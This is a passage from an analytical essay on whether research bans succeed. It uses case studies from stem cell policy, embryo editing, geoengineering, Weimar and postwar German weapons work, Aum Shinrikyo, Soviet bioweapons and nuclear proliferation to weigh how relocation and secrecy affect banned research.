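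The American shortfall was about 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The 2001 figure is suspicious because Bush announced the policy in August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. But if a scientist dropped a project when the result became known in December 2000, the paper probably wouldn't have appeared until late 2001 anyway, so something else may have contributed.

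A comparison with other countries can also exaggerate a loss. If American output falls from 100 papers to 80 and foreign laboratories take over the work, raising their output from 100 to 120, the ratio of American to foreign papers drops by a third, but the world total stays at 200. However, Furman and colleagues found no significant rise in foreign embryonic stem cell research relative to RNA interference, which suggests that foreign laboratories didn't take over most of the missing work.

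#### Who recovered

The recovery began at rich universities. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 percent on average, then recovered almost completely after 2003. Output at other American institutions fell by about 46 percent and only partly recovered. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million from donors by 2006. By comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

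Foreign partners helped too. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, while papers by Americans alone were affected most. State money came after the recovery had started. California voted in November 2004 to spend $3 billion over ten years, but lawsuits held up the money, and no state awarded any research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

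Finding a new funder took time that scientists could have spent on research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took so much time and diverted resources from other things. Furman and colleagues also compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. In this comparison, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrusted the comparison because scientists could switch between the two fields. But if many Americans had switched to adult and animal cells, the gap should have looked wider, so perhaps the policy also discouraged some unrestricted work.

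A government that withholds money from research may lose influence over it. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how American research on in vitro fertilisation continued in the 1980s on clinic fees and donations after federal funding became impossible. A congressional agency observed in 1988 that, without federal funding, the government had lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

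#### The whole decade

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant overall effect. They counted papers published up to 2010 and credited each one to every country where an author worked.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
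| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules or norms | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also saw an American lag in the early 2000s. But only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published worldwide by the end of 2010 appeared in the first five years, so the decade's total mostly reflects the period after the recovery.

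The table also suggests that legal restrictions reduce research more than a loss of funding does. The restrictive countries, which included Germany, Italy and Japan, produced less than half the share expected from their work in the other two fields. But classifying the countries required judgement, and *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) counted Japan as permissive.

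Moon and Cho looked separately at the creation of new cell lines, the work that Bush had singled out. From 2002 to 2005, the American share of that work was 15.8 percentage points lower than the American share of the whole field. The combined share of seven permissive countries was 17.8 points higher than their share of the whole field. Other countries therefore seem to have filled much of the gap in the work that the policy targeted, while Americans concentrated on research with existing lines. Creating new lines accounted for less than a tenth of the field's papers, so this change hardly affects the totals.

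#### Did the scientists leave?

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed American stem cell scientists in the autumn of 2005. His *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) reports that 34 percent of stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent in less controversial fields. In states with restrictive laws, stem cell scientists rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale than other factors would predict. According to another article by Levine about the survey, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had a job offer from abroad in the previous year.

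But scientists who consider leaving an institution may not leave it, or may stay in the country. Only 35 percent of the scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to reply. The addresses on scientists' later papers show no exodus. Moves abroad seem to have risen briefly in 2003 and then fallen back, and moves to California rose after the state promised its $3 billion. American scientists could continue their work by moving within the country, which they couldn't do under a national ban.

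### Doctors who took their patients abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went abroad, but only for a few days' work. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, by putting healthy genes into patients' bone marrow cells. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reports that he tried this in July 1980 on one woman in Israel and another in Italy, while waiting for permission to do it at home. UCLA's ethics committee turned his application down.

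UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division when the story broke that October, and he later resigned from the post. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that he was censured for misleading regulators and barred from NIH funding. Accounts differ on how much money he lost. MDWiki's *Martin Cline* mentions several grants, while *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* refers to all his federal funding. Cline said in his defense that he knew of nobody else in the country with his exact mix of skills.

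The American authorities could punish Cline because he had kept his American job and grants. He also gained very little from the trip, since neither woman's disease improved and the first approved trial of gene therapy didn't begin until 1990. The trip probably made the field more cautious, because it led the NIH to extend its reviews to gene therapy in patients.

John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used the same approach with more success. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* describes a pregnancy his team reported in China in 2003 after moving the nucleus of one woman's fertilised egg into another woman's. None of the three fetuses survived, and China's health ministry quickly prohibited the technique. In 2016 Zhang announced the birth of a healthy boy after a related procedure. He had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where he said there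 were no rules. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the technique.

Zhang needed a foreign country only for the final step. The skilled work stayed in New York, so anyone tracking the movement of laboratories or scientists would have noticed nothing.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Three American start-ups that came to public attention in 2025 could work in a similar way. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, so a company can't get permission for a trial in the United States. In many states, though, it can use private money to edit embryos in the laboratory.

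Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced in October 2025 that it had raised almost $30 million to study whether embryos could be safely edited to prevent disease. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that it had looked into working in countries including the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics, founded in New York by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the geneticist Eriona Hysolli, also wanted to prevent inherited disease and planned to start with animals. Bootstrap Bio, which was also interested in improving healthy children, had much less money and reportedly considered working in Honduras.

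None of them had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Preventive said it would publish its results and wouldn't go ahead unless it could show that the method was safe, so its interest in the Emirates didn't mean it planned to start immediately. In May 2025, three professional and industry groups had called for a ten-year international moratorium on gene-edited babies.

Unlike He Jiankui, who hid his work from the authorities, the companies recruited staff and investors under their own names. If a host country gave permission, they could hire good embryologists and monitor the children for years. That might make the first attempts safer than his, which counts against Kurzweil's fear that restrictions leave the work to irresponsible people. It would also make the work more likely to continue.

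### Make Sunsets

Make Sunsets shows that getting around a restriction can take little effort but may also achieve little. In April 2022 its founder, Luke Iseman, released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, without asking anyone for permission. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, which forms droplets in the stratosphere that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth slightly. The balloons had no tracking instruments, so Iseman couldn't tell whether they had reached the stratosphere.

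He then started a company that sold "cooling credits" at $10 per gram. In January 2023, after the press reported the launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit such experiments, because nobody had given notice or obtained consent. The company moved its launches to Nevada the next month. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where.

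The displacement rate here is close to 1, but the amount of work displaced is tiny. By comparison, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put more than 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Cooling the Earth on purpose would take aircraft and billions of dollars, which any government would notice.

Meanwhile, a group at Harvard had spent years planning a small, carefully measured experiment. It hoped to fly its equipment in Sweden in 2021 as a test, without releasing any particles, but the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight after indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Critics of bans could reasonably point out that the careful scientists stopped while Iseman continued, although he learned almost nothing that would help anyone cool the planet.

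### German weapons in the Soviet Union

A government can move banned work more thoroughly than a doctor or a start-up, because it can pay for the work and protect the people who do it. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, submarines, poison gas or an air force. The German army found a partner in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and wanted German technology.

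The army ran three secret sites there. Its flying school at Lipetsk opened in 1925, trained at least a couple of hundred airmen and tested new aircraft. The army also tested poison gas at a site called Tomka and opened a tank school near Kazan in 1929. German firms built about ten prototype tanks for the tank school and called them tractors. The navy worked through a German-owned office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign customers, including Finland, and German crews helped to test them.

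The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the Soviet arrangement in December 1926. The Allies did little about it, and their inspectors left Germany the following month. Hitler, who was hostile to the Soviet Union and preparing to rearm at home, closed the sites in 1933.

The work Germany moved abroad produced little equipment. Ten prototypes were too few for a tank force, and in 1933 Germany still had no air force that could fight a major war. The people and the designs mattered more. In June 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines, and the German navy commissioned its first new one 11 days later. The navy had secretly assembled the boats from the Dutch office's designs.

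The treaty kept Germany almost without these weapons for about 15 years, but the work abroad shortened the time Germany needed to build them once it stopped obeying. That work would have been much harder if the Soviet Union had refused to help, because nobody could have flown fighters or driven tanks unnoticed in Germany, which was crowded and full of inspectors.

### The Allied controls of 1946

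After the Second World War, the Allies occupied Germany and controlled its research directly. An April 1946 law banned military research and whole areas of applied science, including nuclear physics, rocket propulsion and aerodynamics. Laboratories had to register and report on their work. West Germany stayed under some of these controls until 1955.

German specialists kept working, mostly because the countries enforcing the ban wanted them. The United States brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian scientists and engineers over the following years, including Wernher von Braun's rocket team. On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops put more than 2,000 specialists on trains to the Soviet Union, most of them without a choice. So the best-known cases of research moving abroad under these controls were government policy, and the Allies were happy for the work to continue as long as Germany didn't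 control it.

Others went to countries that had not imposed the ban. Kurt Tank, who had designed fighters for the German air force, moved to Argentina with a group of colleagues and built a jet that first flew in 1950 but never went into mass production. A country that permits and funds research also needs people who can tell good research from bad. Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who also went to Argentina, persuaded President Juan Perón that he had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Perón announced this in 1951, and a committee of Argentine scientists found the next year that it was untrue.

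The Allies stopped at least one attempt to move equipment. In the early 1950s Brazil ordered three uranium-enrichment centrifuges from German scientists, and in 1954 occupation officials seized the machines before they could leave Germany. Brazil received them only after the controls had ended.

Other knowledge about centrifuges spread further. The Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, and he helped develop a much better design there. After his release in 1956, he reproduced it in the United States from memory, and it became the basis of uranium enrichment in many countries. The ban on nuclear research in Germany did nothing to prevent this, and the Soviet decision to put prisoners to work on centrifuges may have contributed to it.

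West Germany itself fell behind. Its engineers couldn't legally design aircraft for about a decade, while other countries went from early jets to supersonic ones, and its new air force began with foreign models. The controls worked fairly well as a restriction on one country, but they could hardly have delayed rockets or jets worldwide, since the Allies were racing to build both.

### What one permissive country undoes

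A single permissive country could defeat a ban on a self-replicating machine that might ruin the planet, but it would do less damage to a ban on editing babies' genes. The harm from gene editing falls mainly on the edited children, and far fewer families would fly abroad and pay a private clinic than would go to a local hospital. A ban could keep the practice uncommon for decades, even if it never ended it.

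Permission alone also attracts fewer scientists than one might think. When Levine asked laboratory heads for the most important factor in a move, 37 percent chose the network of potential collaborators and 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules made a country more attractive, but that China appealed mostly to American scientists of Chinese origin. For *Follow the Money*, Russo (2005) interviewed Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell scientist in Bonn, Germany, who stayed there even though he found the rules suffocating and said he thought about leaving every day.

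The home country can make leaving less useful by forbidding its citizens to fund or join the work abroad and by refusing to license the product. German scientists worried for years that they might face prosecution for collaborating on foreign research that was illegal at home, until parliament changed the law in 2008. Such rules don't work against people who cut all ties with their home country, or against a government that sends its own officers abroad.

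A rival government with good laboratories is a much bigger problem than a small country with loose rules. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine said that American reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. A national ban can therefore encourage competitors who might otherwise have stayed out. If a technology is expensive, an agreement among the few countries with the money and expertise to develop it would keep more research from moving abroad than an agreement among 150 others. But with a cheap technology like embryo editing, a single clinic in any country outside the agreement might be enough to continue the work.

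## What secrecy and isolation cost a research programme

A clinic in a permissive country can hire staff, buy equipment and consult experts openly. Underground researchers have to manage without most of that. The second and third premises of the argument against bans are that committed researchers will have the means to continue and that nobody will stop them. These premises are connected, because the more precautions a group takes against the police, the less time, money and help it has left for research.

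### Skill that instructions don't convey

Some of a laboratory's expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and personal contact and which written instructions don't convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on it. Their summary for newspaper readers, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compared tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

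The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much of this skill they would need. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

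These comparisons don't isolate tacit knowledge, since the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives a cleaner example. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, one so badly that it didn't knock over the test tower. However, the designers were trying new ideas, and they might have done better if they had copied an existing design.

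MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of skill in a framework for making disarmament hard to reverse. The loss would also matter for a long research ban, because the people best able to continue in secret, those who worked in the field before the ban, would grow old.

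Dennis is more cautious. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because he thinks a secret programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. He also points out that equipment can replace skill. When the DNA-copying method PCR was new, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. If legal research in neighbouring fields keeps improving the tools, a secret group that starts twenty years after a ban may find the work easier than one that starts the next day.

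### Small groups that can't talk

Secret organisations often divide their people into compartments, so that one arrest or defection gives away as little as possible. This also prevents useful conversations. A group of *n* people contains

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. Sixty researchers who can all talk to one another form 1,770 pairs. If they work in six sealed teams of ten, only 270 pairs remain, a loss of 85 percent. Most of the lost pairs would have had little to discuss, so output would fall by much less than that, but nobody can tell in advance which conversations will matter.

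At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman supervised a group of young technicians who ran calculations without knowing what they were for, until he got permission to tell them. By his account, they solved three problems in the nine months before he told them and nine in the three months after. This is one man's recollection, and the technicians had also found better ways to organise the work.

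A hidden group also loses outside critics. Scientists catch many of their mistakes by showing results to people eager to prove them wrong. Ronald Richter, who persuaded President Perón that he had achieved nuclear fusion, had built his laboratory on a secluded island and had never published in a peer-reviewed journal, according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. The Argentine physicists who could have corrected Richter sooner were not involved in the project. Ideologically motivated researchers may get especially little criticism, because they tend to work with people who share their hopes.

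A group could make up for some of these losses by growing, but every new member is another person who might talk. If each member has a chance *q* of exposing the group in a given year, the chance that *n* people stay hidden for *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

With *q* at 1 percent, ten people have a 37 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years, while a hundred people have about one chance in 23,000. The 1 percent is illustrative, and a careful group would choose reliable people, but a group that wants to stay hidden for years still has a strong reason to stay small.

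### Suppliers and recruits

Researchers have to buy materials, and suppliers can report suspicious buyers. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from an American culture collection. Private individuals could legally acquire the bacteria at the time. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Harris grew impatient and telephoned to complain about the delay. The staff became suspicious when he described his planned experiments, and the police found the unopened vials in his car.

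Buying on the black market avoids such questions, but a customer who can't complain to a court or show the goods to an outside expert is easy to cheat. Dennis suggests that an unscrupulous dealer might sell defective equipment to buyers who couldn't tell the difference. Recruitment has the same problem. Hymans writes that governments seeking nuclear weapons get job applications from con men, cranks and spies as well as from real weapons scientists, and often can't tell them apart.

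It is hard to say how much these handicaps slow a hidden group, because a group that hides well leaves no records. But economists and policy researchers have measured the effects of some of them separately, among scientists and firms working legally.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the isolation with a boycott to punish their German colleagues for helping the war effort.

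*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to estimate how much scientists depend on foreign research. It combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to the share going to recent work from the home country. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new research and weren't just refusing to cite it.

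They then compared fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had lost access to the top 1 percent of research suffered at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

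War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues checked whether these explained the result. It held when they compared scientists in the same field and camp, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on weapons. They also went through more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research hadn't died at an unusual rate.

A 30 percent loss is modest for such a severe break, but these scientists could still publish, teach and talk to everyone on their own side, which a hidden group can't do. A hidden group can, however, read whatever other people publish, which the scientists of 1914 often couldn't. Isolation would therefore hurt it most on the banned subject itself, and only if the ban had stopped open research elsewhere, because after a national ban the group could still read foreign journals.

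### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm the country's defence. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors had no right of appeal and risked up to two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

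The economist Daniel Gross used this common end date to compare long and short periods of secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). An invention from 1941 might have stayed secret for four years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each secret patent with others of the same type from the same year. Among patents by inventors outside the government's wartime research effort, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than one from 1940. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on inventions, meaning that people did take up the ideas, but later.

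Gross found no detectable loss for firms that worked for the government's wartime research office. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Secrecy may therefore do much less damage inside a large organisation whose members can consult one another than to an isolated inventor.

The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy. The orders did hide the inventions, since terms from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

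Patent citations are an imperfect measure of progress. The patent office didn't print them until 1947, and examiners, not inventors, chose most of them. Gross also couldn't tell whether firms that stopped patenting in heavily restricted fields had stopped inventing or were keeping their inventions secret. His study measures the loss to others who would have built on an invention, not the loss to its inventor. That loss still matters for a ban, because underground groups that can't share results must each solve every problem themselves. Five such groups working on the same technology may advance hardly faster than the best of them would alone.

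### American rules on dangerous germs

After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened controls on the most dangerous germs. Laboratories had to register, accept inspections and submit their staff to government background checks. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted the papers published per million dollars of American funding before and after the change. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a comparison.

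| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on restricted germs. But the cost of a paper on *Klebsiella*, which was not restricted, also rose about 1.5-fold. After adjusting for that rise, the cost of a paper increased about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

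The rules probably caused only part of this. Morse, who helped design the first version of the rules, objects that Dias and colleagues didn't consider what kind of research people were doing. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost much more than test-tube work. Funding had also risen sharply after the attacks, and a new laboratory costs a lot before it produces any papers.

The number of papers on both germs rose because the extra money more than made up for the lost efficiency. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that the mass departure of scientists some people had predicted did not happen. New researchers entered the field, although many didn't stay. Dual-use controls can therefore make research much more expensive without reducing it, if somebody is willing to pay. An underground laboratory would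 avoid the paperwork and inspections, but it would need its own security and couldn't get extra funding from Congress.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo comes close to the determined group that critics of bans have in mind. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught his followers to hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological work had studied for a doctorate in virology.

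*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons efforts, partly from interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes a long series of failures. The cult tried to spread germ weapons in 1990 and 1993. Each time it produced large quantities without first showing that the material was harmful, and apparently nobody fell ill, including members who had accidentally exposed themselves.

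Fear of the police also hindered Aum's biological weapons work. The cult didn't order its biological material from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order, and Bleek thinks it probably never obtained a dangerous strain. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for buying land fraudulently. The cult feared a raid would follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It didn't resume its biological work until 1992, so the false alarm may have delayed that work by more than a year.

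But much of the failure had little to do with secrecy. Asahara set priorities on a whim, so the cult kept dropping one weapon for another, and it also spent time on plasma guns and machines for causing earthquakes. A better organised group with the same money might have got much further.

The cult's chemical weapons did work. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig attributed the difference to tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe".

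Aum is poor evidence that hidden groups can keep advancing a field, because it was trying to copy weapons that governments had made decades earlier. It is much better evidence that such groups can be dangerous, because it kept trying after each failure and for years nobody stopped it. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack.

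### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme into the largest in history. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, while the military kept running its own laboratories. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

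State backing removed most of the obstacles that Aum faced. The Soviet programme could recruit good graduates, read foreign journals and order equipment through ordinary industry, and its scientists had no reason to fear the police. It also survived an accident in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued for another decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, revealed the scale of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989.

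If each employee had had a 1 percent chance of exposing the programme each year, there would have been hundreds of leaks annually. A government can keep the number far lower by watching its staff and restricting their travel. It can also deny any leaks that occur, whereas a single leak can end an underground group.

Even so, the programme achieved less than its size suggests. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that its years of genetic engineering added few usable weapons to those the Soviet military already had. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compared several state programmes with Aum in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), attributes such disappointments largely to how the programmes organised their people. Soviet institutes were strictly compartmentalised, and their staff knew little of one another's results. Moving production of an existing weapon to a new site took several years, even though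 the site received experienced staff as well as written instructions. In her account, small covert programmes had even more trouble because hiding made it harder to bring the right specialists together and retain them.

### Why later nuclear projects took longer

Hymans found a similar pattern in nuclear weapons. He counted 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb.

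| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Iran's project was still unresolved when Hymans wrote in 2013. It is surprising that later projects did worse, because they could use published science and buy equipment that the first ones had to invent. Lack of money doesn't explain it, since Iraq spent about a billion dollars without getting a bomb, and the countries that failed were on average richer than those that succeeded.

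Hymans thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and made most new projects illegal, explains only part of this. Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and international inspectors missed Iraq's large programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (The Diplomat, 2012), he grants that such controls have had an effect in recent years but says the main cause lies inside the countries themselves.

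In his view, nuclear projects succeed when scientists control their own work and want the project to succeed. Rulers who face few institutional limits tend to interfere, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere. After Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered a weapon, and his scientists responded eagerly. In 1987 Saddam's relative Hussein Kamel took charge. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel abruptly changed the technical approach and relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. China was just as authoritarian, but Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran its project, protected his experts and said, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule.

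Hymans may underrate how much secrecy hampers a project. Even when inspections are weak, a government that fears discovery still has to split up its teams, buy through middlemen and watch its own staff. Some of what he calls bad management could be a response to that fear. With only ten later projects, nobody can separate the effects of secrecy from those of bad management with much confidence.

His evidence on motivation is directly relevant to researchers driven by ideology. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered a bomb, but even with a budget and a police force he couldn't make reluctant scientists do inventive work. Many of the young scientists his country had sent to Western laboratories learned there that leading physicists found such weapons repugnant and that they themselves could have better careers abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers left. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed connected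 to Western colleagues and became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons.

Underground groups under a research ban, however, would consist mostly of people who want to be there, so they would have the commitment that Tito's scientists lacked. Harsh enforcement might also create more committed researchers. Hymans writes that after the killing of a young Iranian chemical engineer, which many people attributed to Israel, large numbers of students at Iran's leading universities reportedly switched to nuclear physics and engineering.

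### Small teams with centrifuges

By contrast, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the technology of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, had stopped being a serious barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. He studied 21 programmes to develop the centrifuge and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In a 2014 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that existing controls wouldn't have prevented those programmes. The full study is *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate that a small plant needs "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians".

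Kemp and Hymans disagree less than it seems. Kemp counted programmes to build centrifuges, which are one part of a weapons project, while Hymans counted complete attempts to get a bomb. Many of Kemp's countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons, so their success with centrifuges doesn't show that they could have completed a bomb in secret. Kemp also says that a country must know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions.

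But his finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on secrecy to slow people down. The early centrifuge was a major research achievement, yet a few decades later a small team with ordinary industrial tools could reproduce it. If a ban holds for a generation, the banned technology may likewise become easier to build as machine tools, computers and training improve for unrelated reasons.

#### A. Q. Khan's network

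Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how far one person can carry tacit knowledge. He worked in the Netherlands for the European enrichment industry in the 1970s, then went home to Pakistan with stolen designs and what he had learned there. Pakistan's project is one of the three later successes that Hymans counts. Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries. The network operated for more than a decade before American and British intelligence helped break it up in 2003.

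The customers benefited to very different degrees. Libya bought a complete set of equipment for an enrichment plant and received plans for a bomb, but its programme made almost no progress. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after Libya gave up in 2003, much of it was still in its packing crates. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have used it. Pakistan had Khan himself and a large organisation of engineers, but even they had to learn by doing. Dennis cites reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, and thinks this hardly sped up the project.

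Khan's network is good evidence that forbidden equipment and documents can cross borders for years, but weaker evidence that the recipients can use them. A ban may work reasonably well despite leaks of papers and machines if the experienced people stay in legal jobs, but a single expert who changes sides can do a lot of damage.

### Why some hidden programmes succeeded

Government backing helps a hidden programme a great deal, but Iraq and Libya had it too. The cases also differ in other ways.

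| Programme | Resources | Who directed the technical work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's germ weapons | A rich cult | A leader without scientific training | No known casualties |
| Iraq's nuclear project | About $1 billion | Increasingly, politicians | No bomb |
| Libya's nuclear project | A purchased kit | Few people able to use it | Almost no progress |
| Pakistan's nuclear project | A state and a returning expert | Scientists and engineers | A bomb |
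| Soviet germ weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | Scientists and officers in compartments | A large arsenal, few new weapons |

The successful programmes had enough experienced people in one place, and their leaders mostly let them make the technical decisions. Quick feedback also helps. An underground LSD chemist knows within hours whether a batch works, and an engineer can see whether a centrifuge runs. But a test is useful only if people accept its result. The Aum cult tried one of its liquids on mice, which showed no ill effects, and sprayed large amounts of it from trucks anyway.

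Most importantly, nearly all these programmes were copying existing technology. Their scientists knew that a bomb or a germ weapon was possible and roughly what it looked like, so they could rule out many wrong approaches. A group continuing banned research on a technology that hasn't been invented doesn't know whether its approach will ever work. Of these cases, the Soviet effort to engineer new germs was the closest to original research, and it did badly for its size.

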